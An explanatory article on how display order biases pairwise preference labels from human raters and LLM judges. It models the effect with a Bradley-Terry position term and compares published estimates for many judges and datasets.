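# Position and Order Effects in Pairwise Preference Data for Training AI

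## What a preference label records, and where display order enters

A pairwise preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater preferred. AI developers collect these labels in large numbers to train language models. They do so because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write a formula for what people want from an answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can write a good one. The rater can be a person, but many developers use an LLM judge, a language model asked to pick the better response. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the labels to train a reward model that scores individual responses, then use those scores to guide the training of another model.

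Every label also comes from a display in which one response appeared first and the other second, or one on the left and the other on the right. Both people and LLM judges choose partly by position, a tendency called the position effect. A reward model scores responses one at a time, so the position effect should not influence its scores, but it still can through the labels.

### From a prompt to a stored label

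A language model writes two responses to a prompt such as "Why is the sky blue?" An interface then puts one response in the first (or left) slot and the other in the second (or right) slot. The rater reads both and picks one. If the rater is an LLM judge, the slots are positions in its prompt, where one response is pasted after the other.

Raters often give a graded answer instead of just choosing one response. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. The Anthropic team still reduced the eight points to a binary signal before training its reward model.

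Ratings can also be processed before they become a label. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, three to five people rated each pair on a signed scale. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. They kept pairs that rounded to zero in the release but left them out of reward-model training. Averaging smooths over disagreement between annotators, but it doesn't reduce a shared bias toward one position unless different annotators saw the pair in different orders.

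Display order is usually lost when a preference is stored. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation for TRL, a widely used library for this kind of training, specifies a preference record with a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. In its example, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". PyTorch's *preference datasets* page specifies the same "chosen" and "rejected" columns. Neither format has a column for which response was shown first. A developer can add one, but the standard training code doesn't use it.

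Some researchers instead record the prompt, response 1, response 2 and which response won. This format preserves the display order only if the numbering matches the order on the screen, and later users of the data cannot check that from the file alone.

The word "chosen" is also misleading. As Lambert points out, the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

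### The Bradley-Terry model and its training loss

To turn "chosen" and "rejected" labels into scores, developers must assume something about how scores produce choices. Nearly all use the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which works in log-odds. An event with probability p has log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for a probability of 50%, 1 for about 73%, and 2 for about 88%. Probabilities of about 27% and 12% have log-odds of −1 and −2. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds back into a probability.

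The model gives each response i a score s_i and sets

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j).

The difference between the two scores, Δ, is the log-odds that i wins. Adding the same constant to every score does not change Δ, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

The Bradley-Terry probability can be interpreted in more than one way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one interpretation. Each response has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and always picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution, this gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. A probability of 60% then means that 60% of annotators would pick response i. The formula also fits a single annotator whose choices vary from one occasion to the next,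 and the labels alone are rarely enough to distinguish the two cases.

The training loss follows from the formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it by maximum likelihood: choose the reward model r that makes the observed labels most probable. For one label this comes to minimizing

−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model scores i at 2.0 and j at 1.6. It then predicts that i wins with probability σ(0.4), or 59.9%. The loss is 0.51 if the rater chose i and 0.91 if the rater chose j. In both cases the update raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability.

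Over many labels for similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the frequency in the data. The pairs are similar rather than identical because the data for reward models are very sparse. Sun and colleagues note that a response typically appears in a single comparison, so N responses yield only N/2 labels. By contrast, one public leaderboard that ranks whole chatbots had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. A reward model can learn from such sparse data because it is a neural network that takes the text as input, so what it learns from one pair, including any distortion in the label, carries over to similar pairs.

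### Adding the position effect

Statisticians met the problem of order long before anyone trained a chatbot. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, give two everyday cases, people who tend to pick the item on the left and sports teams that do better at home, and trace the usual remedy to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. The remedy adds one number to the log-odds. Write b for the log-odds added in favour of the response in the first slot. Then

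log-odds that i wins = Δ + b when i is first,

log-odds that i wins = Δ − b when i is second.

A positive b favours the first slot, and a negative b favours the second. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation with the same sign for LLM judges and gives each judge its own b. Conventions differ, so the sign is worth checking in any paper. Mattos and Ramos, for example, add their order term to the opponent's side, so a positive value counts against the first-named item.

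Suppose a pair has Δ = 0.4 and b = 1, so response i is somewhat better and the rater strongly favors the first slot.

| Display | Log-odds that i wins | Probability that i wins |
|---|---|---|
| i first | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | 80.2% |
| i second | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | 35.4% |
| no position effect | 0.4 | 59.9% |

The better response wins four times in five when shown first but loses about two times in three when shown second, so most labels go to whichever response came first. Display order affects the label most when the gap between the responses is small. With the same b and a larger gap of 4, order would make only a small difference: response i would win 99.3% of the time when first and 95.3% when second.

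Treating b as a single constant is a simplification. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) proposes a model for tournament chess in which the order effect can be larger between stronger players. For responses, b could similarly change with the quality of the pair or the kind of question.

Within this model it is easy to say what the label would record if place did not count. The order-free preference between two responses is the preference that remains once the contribution of their slots is removed: a log-odds of Δ, or a probability of σ(Δ), which is 59.9% in the example. Cai and colleagues define the same quantity under the name of position-debiased preference. (Whether a person whose choice changes with the order has any such preference underneath is a harder question, which belongs to the theory of choice with frames.)

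The order-free preference differs from the average over the two orders because the logistic curve flattens away from the middle. Being in the first slot adds about 20 percentage points to i's chances, while being in the second subtracts about 24, so the average of 80.2% and 35.4% is 57.8%. In log-odds, 57.8% is 0.32, about a fifth smaller than the order-free gap of 0.4. More generally, Cai and colleagues note that when b is not zero, a single set of Bradley-Terry scores usually cannot fit order-averaged data exactly.

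The missing column matters because a reward model trained only on "chosen" and "rejected" labels fits how often each response was chosen, whatever the display order. If a team always puts its newest model's output first, and that output resembles response i, the reward model will learn a gap of 1.4. If the team always puts it second, the reward model will learn a gap of −0.6 and rank the worse response higher. If each order appears half the time, the reward model will rank the responses correctly but learn too small a gap, 0.32.

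The shrinkage gets severe when b is large. *OSCAR* (2026) fits a model of LLM judges whose sensitivity parameter measures how closely verdicts follow quality. As the position effect rises from 0 to 4, the fitted sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.08 if the model omits position, but stays at 1 if the model includes it. An analyst who didn't know which slot each response was in would conclude that the judge could barely tell good from bad, when it could tell them apart well but also strongly favored one position.

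### Direction and noise

Primacy is the tendency to favour the first response shown, and recency is the tendency to favour the last, which in a pair is the second.

The evidence suggests that the direction of the bias is not a fixed trait of a judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini showed primacy, with the first response winning most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model leaned toward the second slot when it compared texts from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Twenty-nine questions is a small sample, but the two results are in opposite directions, so an estimate of b from one task and prompt wording is a poor guide to its value for another.

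Position is also only one reason why labels disagree. Raters misread, waver and differ in taste, without necessarily favouring either slot. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even with b = 0, two independent raters who see the same pair in the same order will disagree 48% of the time at a gap of 0.4. Collecting more labels averages this noise away, but if the order stays the same, the position effect remains and the estimate converges on the wrong value.

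A judge can have almost no noise and still have a large position effect, which repeating a question in the same order cannot reveal. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point out that a judge that always picked the first slot would agree with itself perfectly on every rerun. They found a milder case in Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. It had the highest test-retest reliability of the judges in their study, 0.992, where 1 is perfect self-agreement. Yet it also had the largest position bias of the 21 judges they measured. Over pairs shown in both orders, its rate of choosing the first slot differed from one half by 0.192.

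A swap test, which judges the same pair in both orders and compares the two labels, can separate a leaning toward one slot from noise, because noise should affect both slots about equally. In *BayesJudge*, the Anthropic model Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 SummEval comparisons. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one, a difference too large to be chance. The remaining 113 followed neither pattern.

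### Position and length

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of LLM judges, listed position bias alongside verbosity bias, the tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no better. Later papers often list the two together as well, but they are different kinds of fault and need different remedies. Position is part of the display, so anyone can change it by swapping the two responses, without altering a word of either. Swapping them does not change their length, which is part of the responses themselves.

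In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put position and length effects into one equation and examine which of them the comparisons can identify. A quantity is identified if unlimited data from a given design would determine it uniquely. The position term is identified in their design because the order varies within a pair while everything else stays fixed. The length term is not identified if each response has its own quality score. Suppose raters favour a longer response by 0.4 in log-odds after any position effect is removed. The response may be better by 0.4 with length having no effect, or better by 0.1 with length adding 0.3. Both accounts predict the same labels in both orders, so collecting more labels would not distinguish them.

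An order-free preference can therefore still depend on response length. The 59.9% in the example excludes the effect of display position, but some of it may come from response i being longer.

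## How far position sways human raters

Good estimates of the position effect in human preference labels are scarce, even though people have produced millions of labels. Researchers usually start by counting how often the response in the first slot won. That count depends on the position effect b, but also on which responses were in each slot. If stronger models filled the second slot more often, it would win more often even if raters ignored position. To attribute an imbalance to position, researchers need to show each pair in both orders, or randomize the order and record it.

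### An uneven split in HelpSteer2-Preference

The clearest imbalance in data built for training reward models comes from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). The team asked a vendor, Scale AI, to give each task to three to five annotators. Each annotator read a prompt and two responses, rated the responses separately on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid but could not choose a tie. The team pooled the three closest answers, as it later did for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, so a task could still end in a tie when annotators disagreed, and about 22% of tasks did.

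Raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. The table also shows the split for slight preferences and for the separate helpfulness ratings. The row for stronger preferences is the total minus the slight ones.

| Measure | Response 1 ahead | Response 2 ahead | Response 2's share, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 36.5% | 41.6% | 53.3% |
| "Slightly better" only | 14.8% | 18.5% | 55.6% |
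| "Better" or "much better" | 21.7% | 23.1% | 51.6% |
| Helpfulness rating | 33.9% | 39.3% | 53.7% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the 53.3% share, which is more than five standard errors from one half, given about 7,100 pairs with a clear winner. Wang and colleagues offer two other explanations. Annotators may have a recency bias, with the response they read later making the stronger impression, or the team may have sampled unevenly, so that stronger models wrote Response 2 more often.

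The helpfulness ratings are weak evidence for whether the second responses were slightly better or benefited from their position. Annotators scored each response on its own scale before comparing them, and Response 2 led by 5.4 points, about the same margin as in the comparisons. Slightly better second responses would produce this result. But the annotators had both responses in front of them while rating, so if the later response makes a stronger impression, that could raise its rating as well as the preference for it.

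The slight preferences also don't show whether the gap between the slots comes from position bias or from better responses in the second slot. They account for 3.7 of the 5.1 points, as expected if position mostly tips close calls, but a small quality advantage for the second slot would tip close calls too, because it adds to the log-odds in the same way as a negative b. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would need to know which model wrote each response and check whether a given model beat the same opponent more often from the second slot.

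If position explained the whole split, b would be roughly −0.13. The conversion is rough because the labels pool several annotators and the pairs differ in their score gaps. The position effect could be larger than this if stronger models filled the first slot more often, because annotators would then have to lean more toward the second slot to produce the same split.

*PerSo* (2026), a benchmark in which people and language models choose between two persuaders, has a similar imbalance with a known cause. The researchers randomized the order, but the correct answer was in the second position in most of the items that people saw. They warn that the human choices therefore partly reflect correctness. Random assignment balances the positions only on average, so a small sample can still be uneven.

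### The same pairs in both orders

Showing people the same pair in both orders avoids this problem because each response appears in both positions. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, did this for CoBBLEr, a benchmark that tests LLM judges for six biases. They also ran four of the tests, including the one for order, on people.

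The researchers drew 15 pairs of model answers for each of 25 questions and showed each pair in both orders, so the 750 pairs they report are 375 distinct pairs shown twice. They recruited 75 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three workers judged all 30 displays for each question, giving 2,250 judgments. Workers chose the answer that was more coherent and better aligned with the question and a reference answer. The instructions told them to open System A's answer first and System B's second, so an answer's slot determined its reading order as well as its place on the screen.

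Koo and colleagues counted a pair as showing first-order bias if a worker chose the first slot both times, and last-order bias if the worker chose the last slot both times. Someone who picked at random would do each about a quarter of the time, and Koo and colleagues' simulated baseline gave 0.24 and 0.25. For humans, they report only the larger of the two shares, 0.20, and do not say which slot it belongs to.

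A share below the random baseline shows that the workers were not simply guessing, but they could still have had a position effect, which would appear as a difference between the two shares. If the other share was also 0.20, the workers had no net lean toward either slot. If it was 0.05, the model with a position term gives a b of about 0.7 or −0.7, which would be large. For comparison, the LLM judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) chose the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second for 4.2%. They clearly leaned toward the first slot, even though 15.0% is below the human workers' 0.20.

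The figure limits how often order could have mattered. The smaller share is between 0 and 0.20, so between 20% and 40% of the pairs were flipped, compared with about 50% for random choice. Many of those flips may be ordinary inconsistency. Agreement between workers was also modest, with an average overlap of 0.39 between their rankings of the models on a scale from 0 to 1.

The design probably makes people look more consistent than they are, because the same worker saw both versions of a pair within a single batch of 30 and could remember the earlier choice and repeat it. An LLM judge that receives each comparison in a fresh prompt cannot do this. Koo and colleagues conclude that, on average, people show these biases less than LLM judges do. For order, the size of any human bias remains unknown without the missing share.

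### Left, right, first and last

Researchers who use crowdsourcing often assume that people favor the left or first item. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) supports this by citing Day's 1969 article in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, "Position bias in paired product tests", and a 2016 paper by Xu, Xiong, Cao and Yao on filtering out biased crowd workers. Comparing two products is not much like comparing two passages of text, which a rater can reread in either order. Day's results are therefore a reason to look for a position effect in preference labels, but they don't show how large it would be.

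Bugakova and colleagues looked for position bias in judgments of text. They built factorBT, a ranking model that allows for each worker sometimes responding to irrelevant features such as screen position. They tested it on a public dataset in which 624 workers made 13,856 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. Some passages had known difficulty levels, which the team used to check the rankings from factorBT and other models. FactorBT's ranking was the most accurate, and the team took this as a sign that the workers had a position bias.

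That inference is indirect, because the factorBT paper doesn't estimate how often the left passage won or how strongly workers favored one side. One of the weaker models in the comparison, taken from the 2016 paper, also had a position term for each worker, so accounting for position was not enough by itself to produce a good ranking. Some of factorBT's advantage may come from other features of the model.

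The more dramatic results in their paper come from simulated workers who always chose the left passage. Bugakova and colleagues added up to as many of these as there were real workers, and found that only factorBT stayed accurate. They ran the same test on two sets of search-result comparisons, of 2,660 and 2,500 judgments, from Yandex, the Russian search company where they worked. These tests show that factorBT can cope with left-biased workers, but they don't measure how common such workers are.

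People may have reasons to favor the first option. Participants in *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using an AI coding assistant, assumed that the assistant had ranked its suggestions and that the top one must be closest to what they wanted. A hurried rater could carry that assumption over to a preference task, where the order usually means nothing. The recency explanation that Wang and colleagues give for HelpSteer2 predicts that raters will favor the second response instead. Research on memory doesn't settle which prediction is right, because people remember both the first and last items in a sequence best and tend to judge them more favorably, and in a pair one response is first and the other is last.

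### Votes in chatbot arenas

Chatbot arenas could provide much better evidence. On these websites, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The sites collect very large numbers of votes, and their operators can randomize which answer appears on which side with almost no effort.

The most precise published figure comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner. Model A won 49.94% of them, which is well within chance of an even split (p = 0.67). Its share was between 49.6% and 50.7% in each of the arena's four modes, which differ in how the two models are selected. Zilinskas and colleagues call position bias negligible.

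With so many votes, the margin of error is only about a quarter of a percentage point. If "A" always meant the left side of the screen and the sides were random, the average b among these voters would almost certainly be within 0.02 of zero. That is much closer to zero than the −0.13 for HelpSteer2 if position explained its whole imbalance.

However, Zilinskas and colleagues also describe the even split as consistent with the "balanced construction" of the public release. If the people who prepared the data balanced the letters A and B after the votes came in, the split would be even whether or not raters favored one side of the screen. The figure is strong evidence only if the letters still match the sides on which raters saw the responses.

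Other researchers do relabel responses in this way, for good reasons. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined three collections of human preferences, including votes from the LMArena website, into 27,734 pairs. They randomly labeled one response in each pair "A" and the other "B". Human choices should therefore split close to evenly between the letters, even if every voter had picked the left-hand answer. This makes it hard to interpret a 50% share in a public dataset without knowing whether the letters were assigned before or after people voted.

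An even split between left and right votes can also hide position bias in individual voters. If half the voters favor the left and half favor the right equally strongly, their biases cancel out in the average. Analysts need many votes from each person to detect this, and arenas often lack them. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena inside a chat application where about 60% of participants had voted on three or fewer comparisons.

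Scale AI includes something like a position term in its ranking model. Users see one response on the left and one on the right, and the ranking model adds a fixed intercept to the log-odds of one side in every comparison. It also includes a term for whichever model the user was already talking to. The intercept can act as an estimate of b if the familiar model appears sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. If it always appeared on the same side, a preference for the familiar model would be indistinguishable from a preference for that side. Scale AI discusses length, formatting and loading time as influences on its users, but gives no figure for the effect of side.

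*Copilot Arena* (2025) took the more usual approach of randomizing the order. It shows programmers two code completions, one above the other, and counts the one the programmer accepts as the winner. Randomizing keeps a preference for the top or bottom from distorting the ranking, since no model gets the better position more often than another. But measuring the position effect also requires comparing the win rates of the two positions. Many arenas probably already have the data for a good estimate.

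### Order across a rating session

A rater usually labels many items in one sitting, so each item also has a place in a sequence. The evidence that this place affects ratings is stronger. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) reviews findings from sports, music competitions, hiring and the courts. In figure skating, for example, performing one place later raises a skater's percentile by 2% on average. In court decisions and loan reviews, a decision tends to go the opposite way from the one before it.

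They also ran randomized experiments with online workers, using a task with a known right answer. Workers saw circles of different sizes one at a time and judged where each ranked in the whole set, without being able to go back. In the first experiment, 240 workers saw five circles, two for each of the 120 possible orders. Early in the sequence, workers gave cautious scores near the middle of the scale. Later they spread their scores out, so a small circle scored lower when it came late and the largest scored somewhat higher.

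A second experiment, with 50 workers, showed how much earlier items can change how people use a rating scale. Everyone saw the same five large circles at the end of a sequence of ten. Workers who had first seen five small circles gave the large ones an average score of 8.99 out of 10. Workers who had already seen the same five large circles gave them 6.78.

Wang and Pananjady's final experiment is the most relevant to the choice between ratings and comparisons. They arranged five circles so that the last was slightly larger than the first but followed three much larger ones. Of the 50 workers who saw this order, 25 correctly remembered at the end that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had scored it no higher than the first.

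Pairwise labels avoid much of this problem. If a rater becomes stricter during a session and marks every response down by the same amount, the gap Δ between the two scores in a pair does not change. Labels that record strength as well as direction can still shift, because a rater who has just seen several lopsided pairs may call the next difference "slight" when it would have looked larger an hour earlier. Pairwise labels also don't keep the position effect b constant. It would grow during the session if a tired rater read the second response less carefully or fell back on one side when the choice was hard, as might happen.

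Dery (2024), in *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*, tested whether presentation order affected students' ratings and comparisons of projects. The data came from 244 university students in ten class sessions, each with 8 to 12 project presentations. Students graded each project after seeing it, and whenever a student gave two projects the same grade, an app asked which was better. Dery found no significant link between a project's place in the session and its grade, and no significant tendency to prefer the earlier or the later of two tied projects.

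The null result is reassuring but doesn't exclude a modest effect. The presentation order was fixed in advance, so each project appeared in only one position and its quality could mask an effect of order. The comparison test also pooled the grades, so a preference for earlier projects at the top of the scale and for later ones at the bottom would partly cancel out. The rankings seem to lean that way. Among projects that a student had graded "Outstanding", the final ranking ran from earliest to latest in 19% of cases and from latest to earliest in 16%. For "Needs improvement", the figures were 14% and 43%. The students also compared talks from memory, while a preference annotator has both responses on the screen.

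The idea that working conditions change what annotators reward when they label responses for AI training is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stress and other conditions may cause such changes over time. Independent changes around a stable preference would behave like ordinary noise, but long work shifts or distressing material that push many annotators in the same direction would distort the reward model. They propose an audit but report no measurements from annotators. They note that such measurements are hard to make with existing datasets, which often include timestamps but seldom record how long an annotator had been working, when they took breaks or what they had seen before.

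### How large the human effect is likely to be

The human evidence is consistent with a small average position effect but doesn't establish one, and the sources disagree on its direction. Raters in HelpSteer2 lean toward the second slot, but nobody has separated the possible causes. Crowdsourcing researchers expect a lean toward the left or first item. The Compar:IA votes show no lean, if the letters attached to the responses reliably indicate position. CoBBLEr's order test has the best design for isolating position in judgments of model responses, but its published result omits the number needed to tell which position raters favored.

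A b of −0.13 would have little effect on most individual labels. The first response would win 46.8% of evenly matched pairs instead of 50%, and results for pairs with a clear winner would hardly change. But it would still bias the learned reward if one model's responses always appeared in the same slot.

An effect of this size is also easy to miss. With a randomized order, a team would need about 1,900 independent labels for an 80% chance of detecting it. Small validation studies usually collect fewer than that, but ordinary preference datasets are much larger, so most teams could measure b for their own annotators if they recorded which slot each response appeared in.

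## How far position sways language-model judges

Position effects are much easier to measure in LLM judges than in people, because a researcher can put each order in a fresh prompt. Order hardly affects some judges' choices, while others choose the response in the same position for most pairs.

### Early findings

In 2023, the MT-Bench study of LLM judges by Zheng and colleagues and *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* by Peiyi Wang and colleagues both reported that a judge's verdict could depend on which answer came first. *RLAIF*, a Google paper from the same year, tested whether a language model could replace human raters in RLHF, and measured the effect in labels meant for training. When shown each pair in both orders, the largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same slot both times for 18% of pairs, the middle version for 21% and the smallest for 56%.

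Random guessing would give 50%, so the 56% could come from guessing, a strong bias toward one position, or a mix of both. Order decided far fewer labels for the two larger models.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, extended this kind of test to 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. They found that order sensitivity varied with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reviews their work, the bias was most pronounced when the two responses were close in quality. A constant b produces the same pattern, so it doesn't show that the underlying bias is stronger on difficult pairs.

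Norman and colleagues put the flip rates in this earlier literature at 25% to 50%. In their own tests in March and April 2026, the median judge flipped 9% of pairs on MT-Bench, which uses human experts' preferences as the reference, and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The lower rates suggest progress, but the earlier studies used different prompts and pairs.

### Position coefficients for fifteen judges

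Xu and colleagues provide the widest set of published log-odds estimates. They wrote answers to a request for an accurate overview of the Moon. Each answer contained six statements, some true and some false, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Each pool held 30 answers, and a judge saw all 435 pairs in both orders. The judge had to reply "A" or "B", with no option for a tie.

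Their position coefficient is the same quantity as b, with the same sign. The table also shows what each value would mean for two equally good responses.

| Judge | b | First slot wins an even pair | Pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 8% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.30 | 21% | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 30% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.31 | 42% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.08 | 48% | 3 |
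| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.01 | 50% | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | 51% | 3 |
| Phi-4 | +0.32 | 58% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.35 | 59% | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.95 | 72% | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | +1.08 | 75% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.18 | 76% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.36 | 80% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.42 | 81% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | +1.74 | 85% | 5 |

Eight of the fifteen judges have a b of 0.95 or more in either direction, at least seven times the size of the −0.13 that would explain the uneven split among HelpSteer2's human raters.

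Some of the largest first-slot effects occur in strong models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 all lean clearly toward the first slot, yet the rankings from their verdicts correctly identified the five best answers in every pool. This was possible partly because each pair appeared in both orders, so the position effect helped every answer as often as it hurt it. The task also contained many ties. Each answer had six statements, so the number of true ones could take only seven values, and at least 50 of the 435 pairs in each pool must have contained two equally accurate answers. A judge that got every unequal pair right and chose the first slot in every tie would rank the answers well and still have a large positive b.

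The signs and broad ordering of these estimates are more reliable than their exact sizes. The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from a single pool, and every pool in the table is about the Moon. When a judge is almost perfectly consistent, the size of its coefficients also depends on the assumptions Xu and colleagues built into the fit to keep the estimates finite.

### How often a verdict survives a swap

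*PRIMEAPE* measured the effect of position more directly, by checking how often a judge gives the same verdict after the two responses change places. It tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs in seven languages, with separate verdicts for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and it allowed ties. On average, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap.

Three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini, pull that average down. They kept only 31% to 44% of their verdicts and often failed to produce a usable one. The other nine judges averaged 73%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at about 87%.

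Verdicts changed in three ways when the order was swapped. The first slot won both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and the second slot won both times in 4.2%. In about 16%, the judge must have called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. The researchers ran each prompt once, so some of these changes are noise. For comparison, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts without any swap when they let it answer with some randomness.

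In the model with a position term, b equals half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two same-slot shares, first over second, because the score gap between the responses cancels out. This gives about +0.6 for the twelve judges together. It gives the same value for GPT-4o-mini, which chose the first slot twice in 22.1% of comparisons and the second slot twice in 6.7%. GPT-5 favored the second slot, choosing it twice in 6.1% of comparisons and the first slot twice in 1.0%, which gives −0.9. These values are approximate because the shares average over criteria and languages in which b may differ.

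Position bias seems to vary with the criterion being judged and the language. In one study, researchers scored each verdict +1 if the judge chose the first response, −1 if it chose the second and 0 for a tie. The average was +0.20 for relevance but only +0.06 for naturalness. It was also two to three times as high in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French. The English pairs came from a different mix of tasks and response models, so language may not be the cause of that difference.

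A judge with no average lean can still be sensitive to order. Qwen3-32B had a position score of −0.01, yet only 68% of its verdicts stayed the same when the responses were swapped. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a similar case. GPT-4.1-mini leaned toward the first response on 17 of 29 questions, which is consistent with chance, but its choices depended significantly on position on 24 of the 29. Its leans toward the first response on some questions and the second on others largely canceled out.

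### Two estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5

Estimates of position bias for the same judge can differ widely. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Xu and colleagues put b at +0.05, practically zero. *BayesJudge*, using the news summaries in SummEval, estimated a coefficient of −2.35, a very strong lean toward the second slot.

The two numbers are on different scales, and they conflict more when converted to the same one. In *BayesJudge*, the position coefficient β is added to the first response's score and subtracted from the second's, so it counts twice in the log-odds. The value comparable with Xu and colleagues' b is therefore 2 × −2.35 = −4.70. At that value, the first response would win about 1% of evenly matched pairs, ignoring ties.

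The team's swap counts offer a check on the doubling. GPT-4o-mini chose the first slot both times for 27 pairs and the second slot both times for 273. Half the natural logarithm of that ratio is −1.16, about twice the reported β of −0.57. For Haiku the counts were 1 and 794, which gives −3.3. That is weaker than −4.70, but a count of one pair is too small to estimate the ratio precisely. Either value would mean that position decided most verdicts.

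The percentages in the same table of results can mislead because they exclude ties and pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Haiku chose the second slot both times in 87% of the remaining pairs and GPT-4o-mini in 83%, but Haiku had 908 such pairs and GPT-4o-mini only 329. If the table covers the team's whole sample of 1,000 pairs, Haiku chose the second slot both times for 79% of all pairs, GPT-4o-mini for 27% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 7%.

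All three judges also appear in Xu and colleagues' study, and for the other two the results agree fairly well.

| Judge | b, Moon overviews (Xu and colleagues) | b, news summaries (*BayesJudge*, doubled) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | −1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | −4.70 |

A good explanation therefore has to account for a large change in Haiku and small changes in the others.

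The treatment of ties is unlikely to explain the difference. Xu and colleagues forced a choice between A and B, while the *BayesJudge* prompt let the judge answer "C" for a tie. Position tends to decide close calls, so a tie option should have made Haiku's second-slot choices rarer on the summaries, but they were far more common. If the table covers all 1,000 pairs, only 92 remain in which Haiku either declared a tie in both orders or preferred the same summary in both, so it cannot have used the tie option consistently on many pairs.

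The tasks and questions differ more. Xu and colleagues asked which answer was "more accurate and complete", and a judge could settle many pairs by spotting a false statement. *BayesJudge* asked for the better summary of a news article without giving criteria, and the judge had to read the article and both summaries before replying with a single letter. Haiku may have lacked a clear basis for choosing and defaulted to the summary it had read last. But the same change of task had little effect on GPT-4o-mini.

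Haiku ran at different temperatures in the two studies, while GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature 0 in both. Temperature controls how random a language model's output is. Haiku ran at 0 for the summaries, but Xu and colleagues left the Claude models at their default setting, which allows some randomness. At temperature 0, a model always gives its most probable answer, so a judge that leans 60 to 40 toward "B" on a close pair will answer "B" on every run. The lower temperature could have turned a moderate lean into a nearly fixed choice, but it could not have created the lean, so the task or the prompt probably matters as well.

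Results from other studies fit this reading. Norman and colleagues ran Haiku at temperature 0 on MT-Bench, and it chose the first slot at a rate only 0.041 away from one half, so temperature 0 alone doesn't produce a lean like the one on SummEval. Cai and colleagues, who collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, list Haiku among the five order-sensitive judges they used for a stress test, along with Mistral-Small 3.2, Qwen3-30B with its reasoning turned off, GLM4-9B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. Their pairs came from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, so Haiku's sensitivity to order isn't confined to news summaries.

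Haiku probably has no single b. Its lean depends on the material, the prompt and probably the temperature. Running it on both sets of pairs with the same prompt, at both temperatures, would show how much each contributes.

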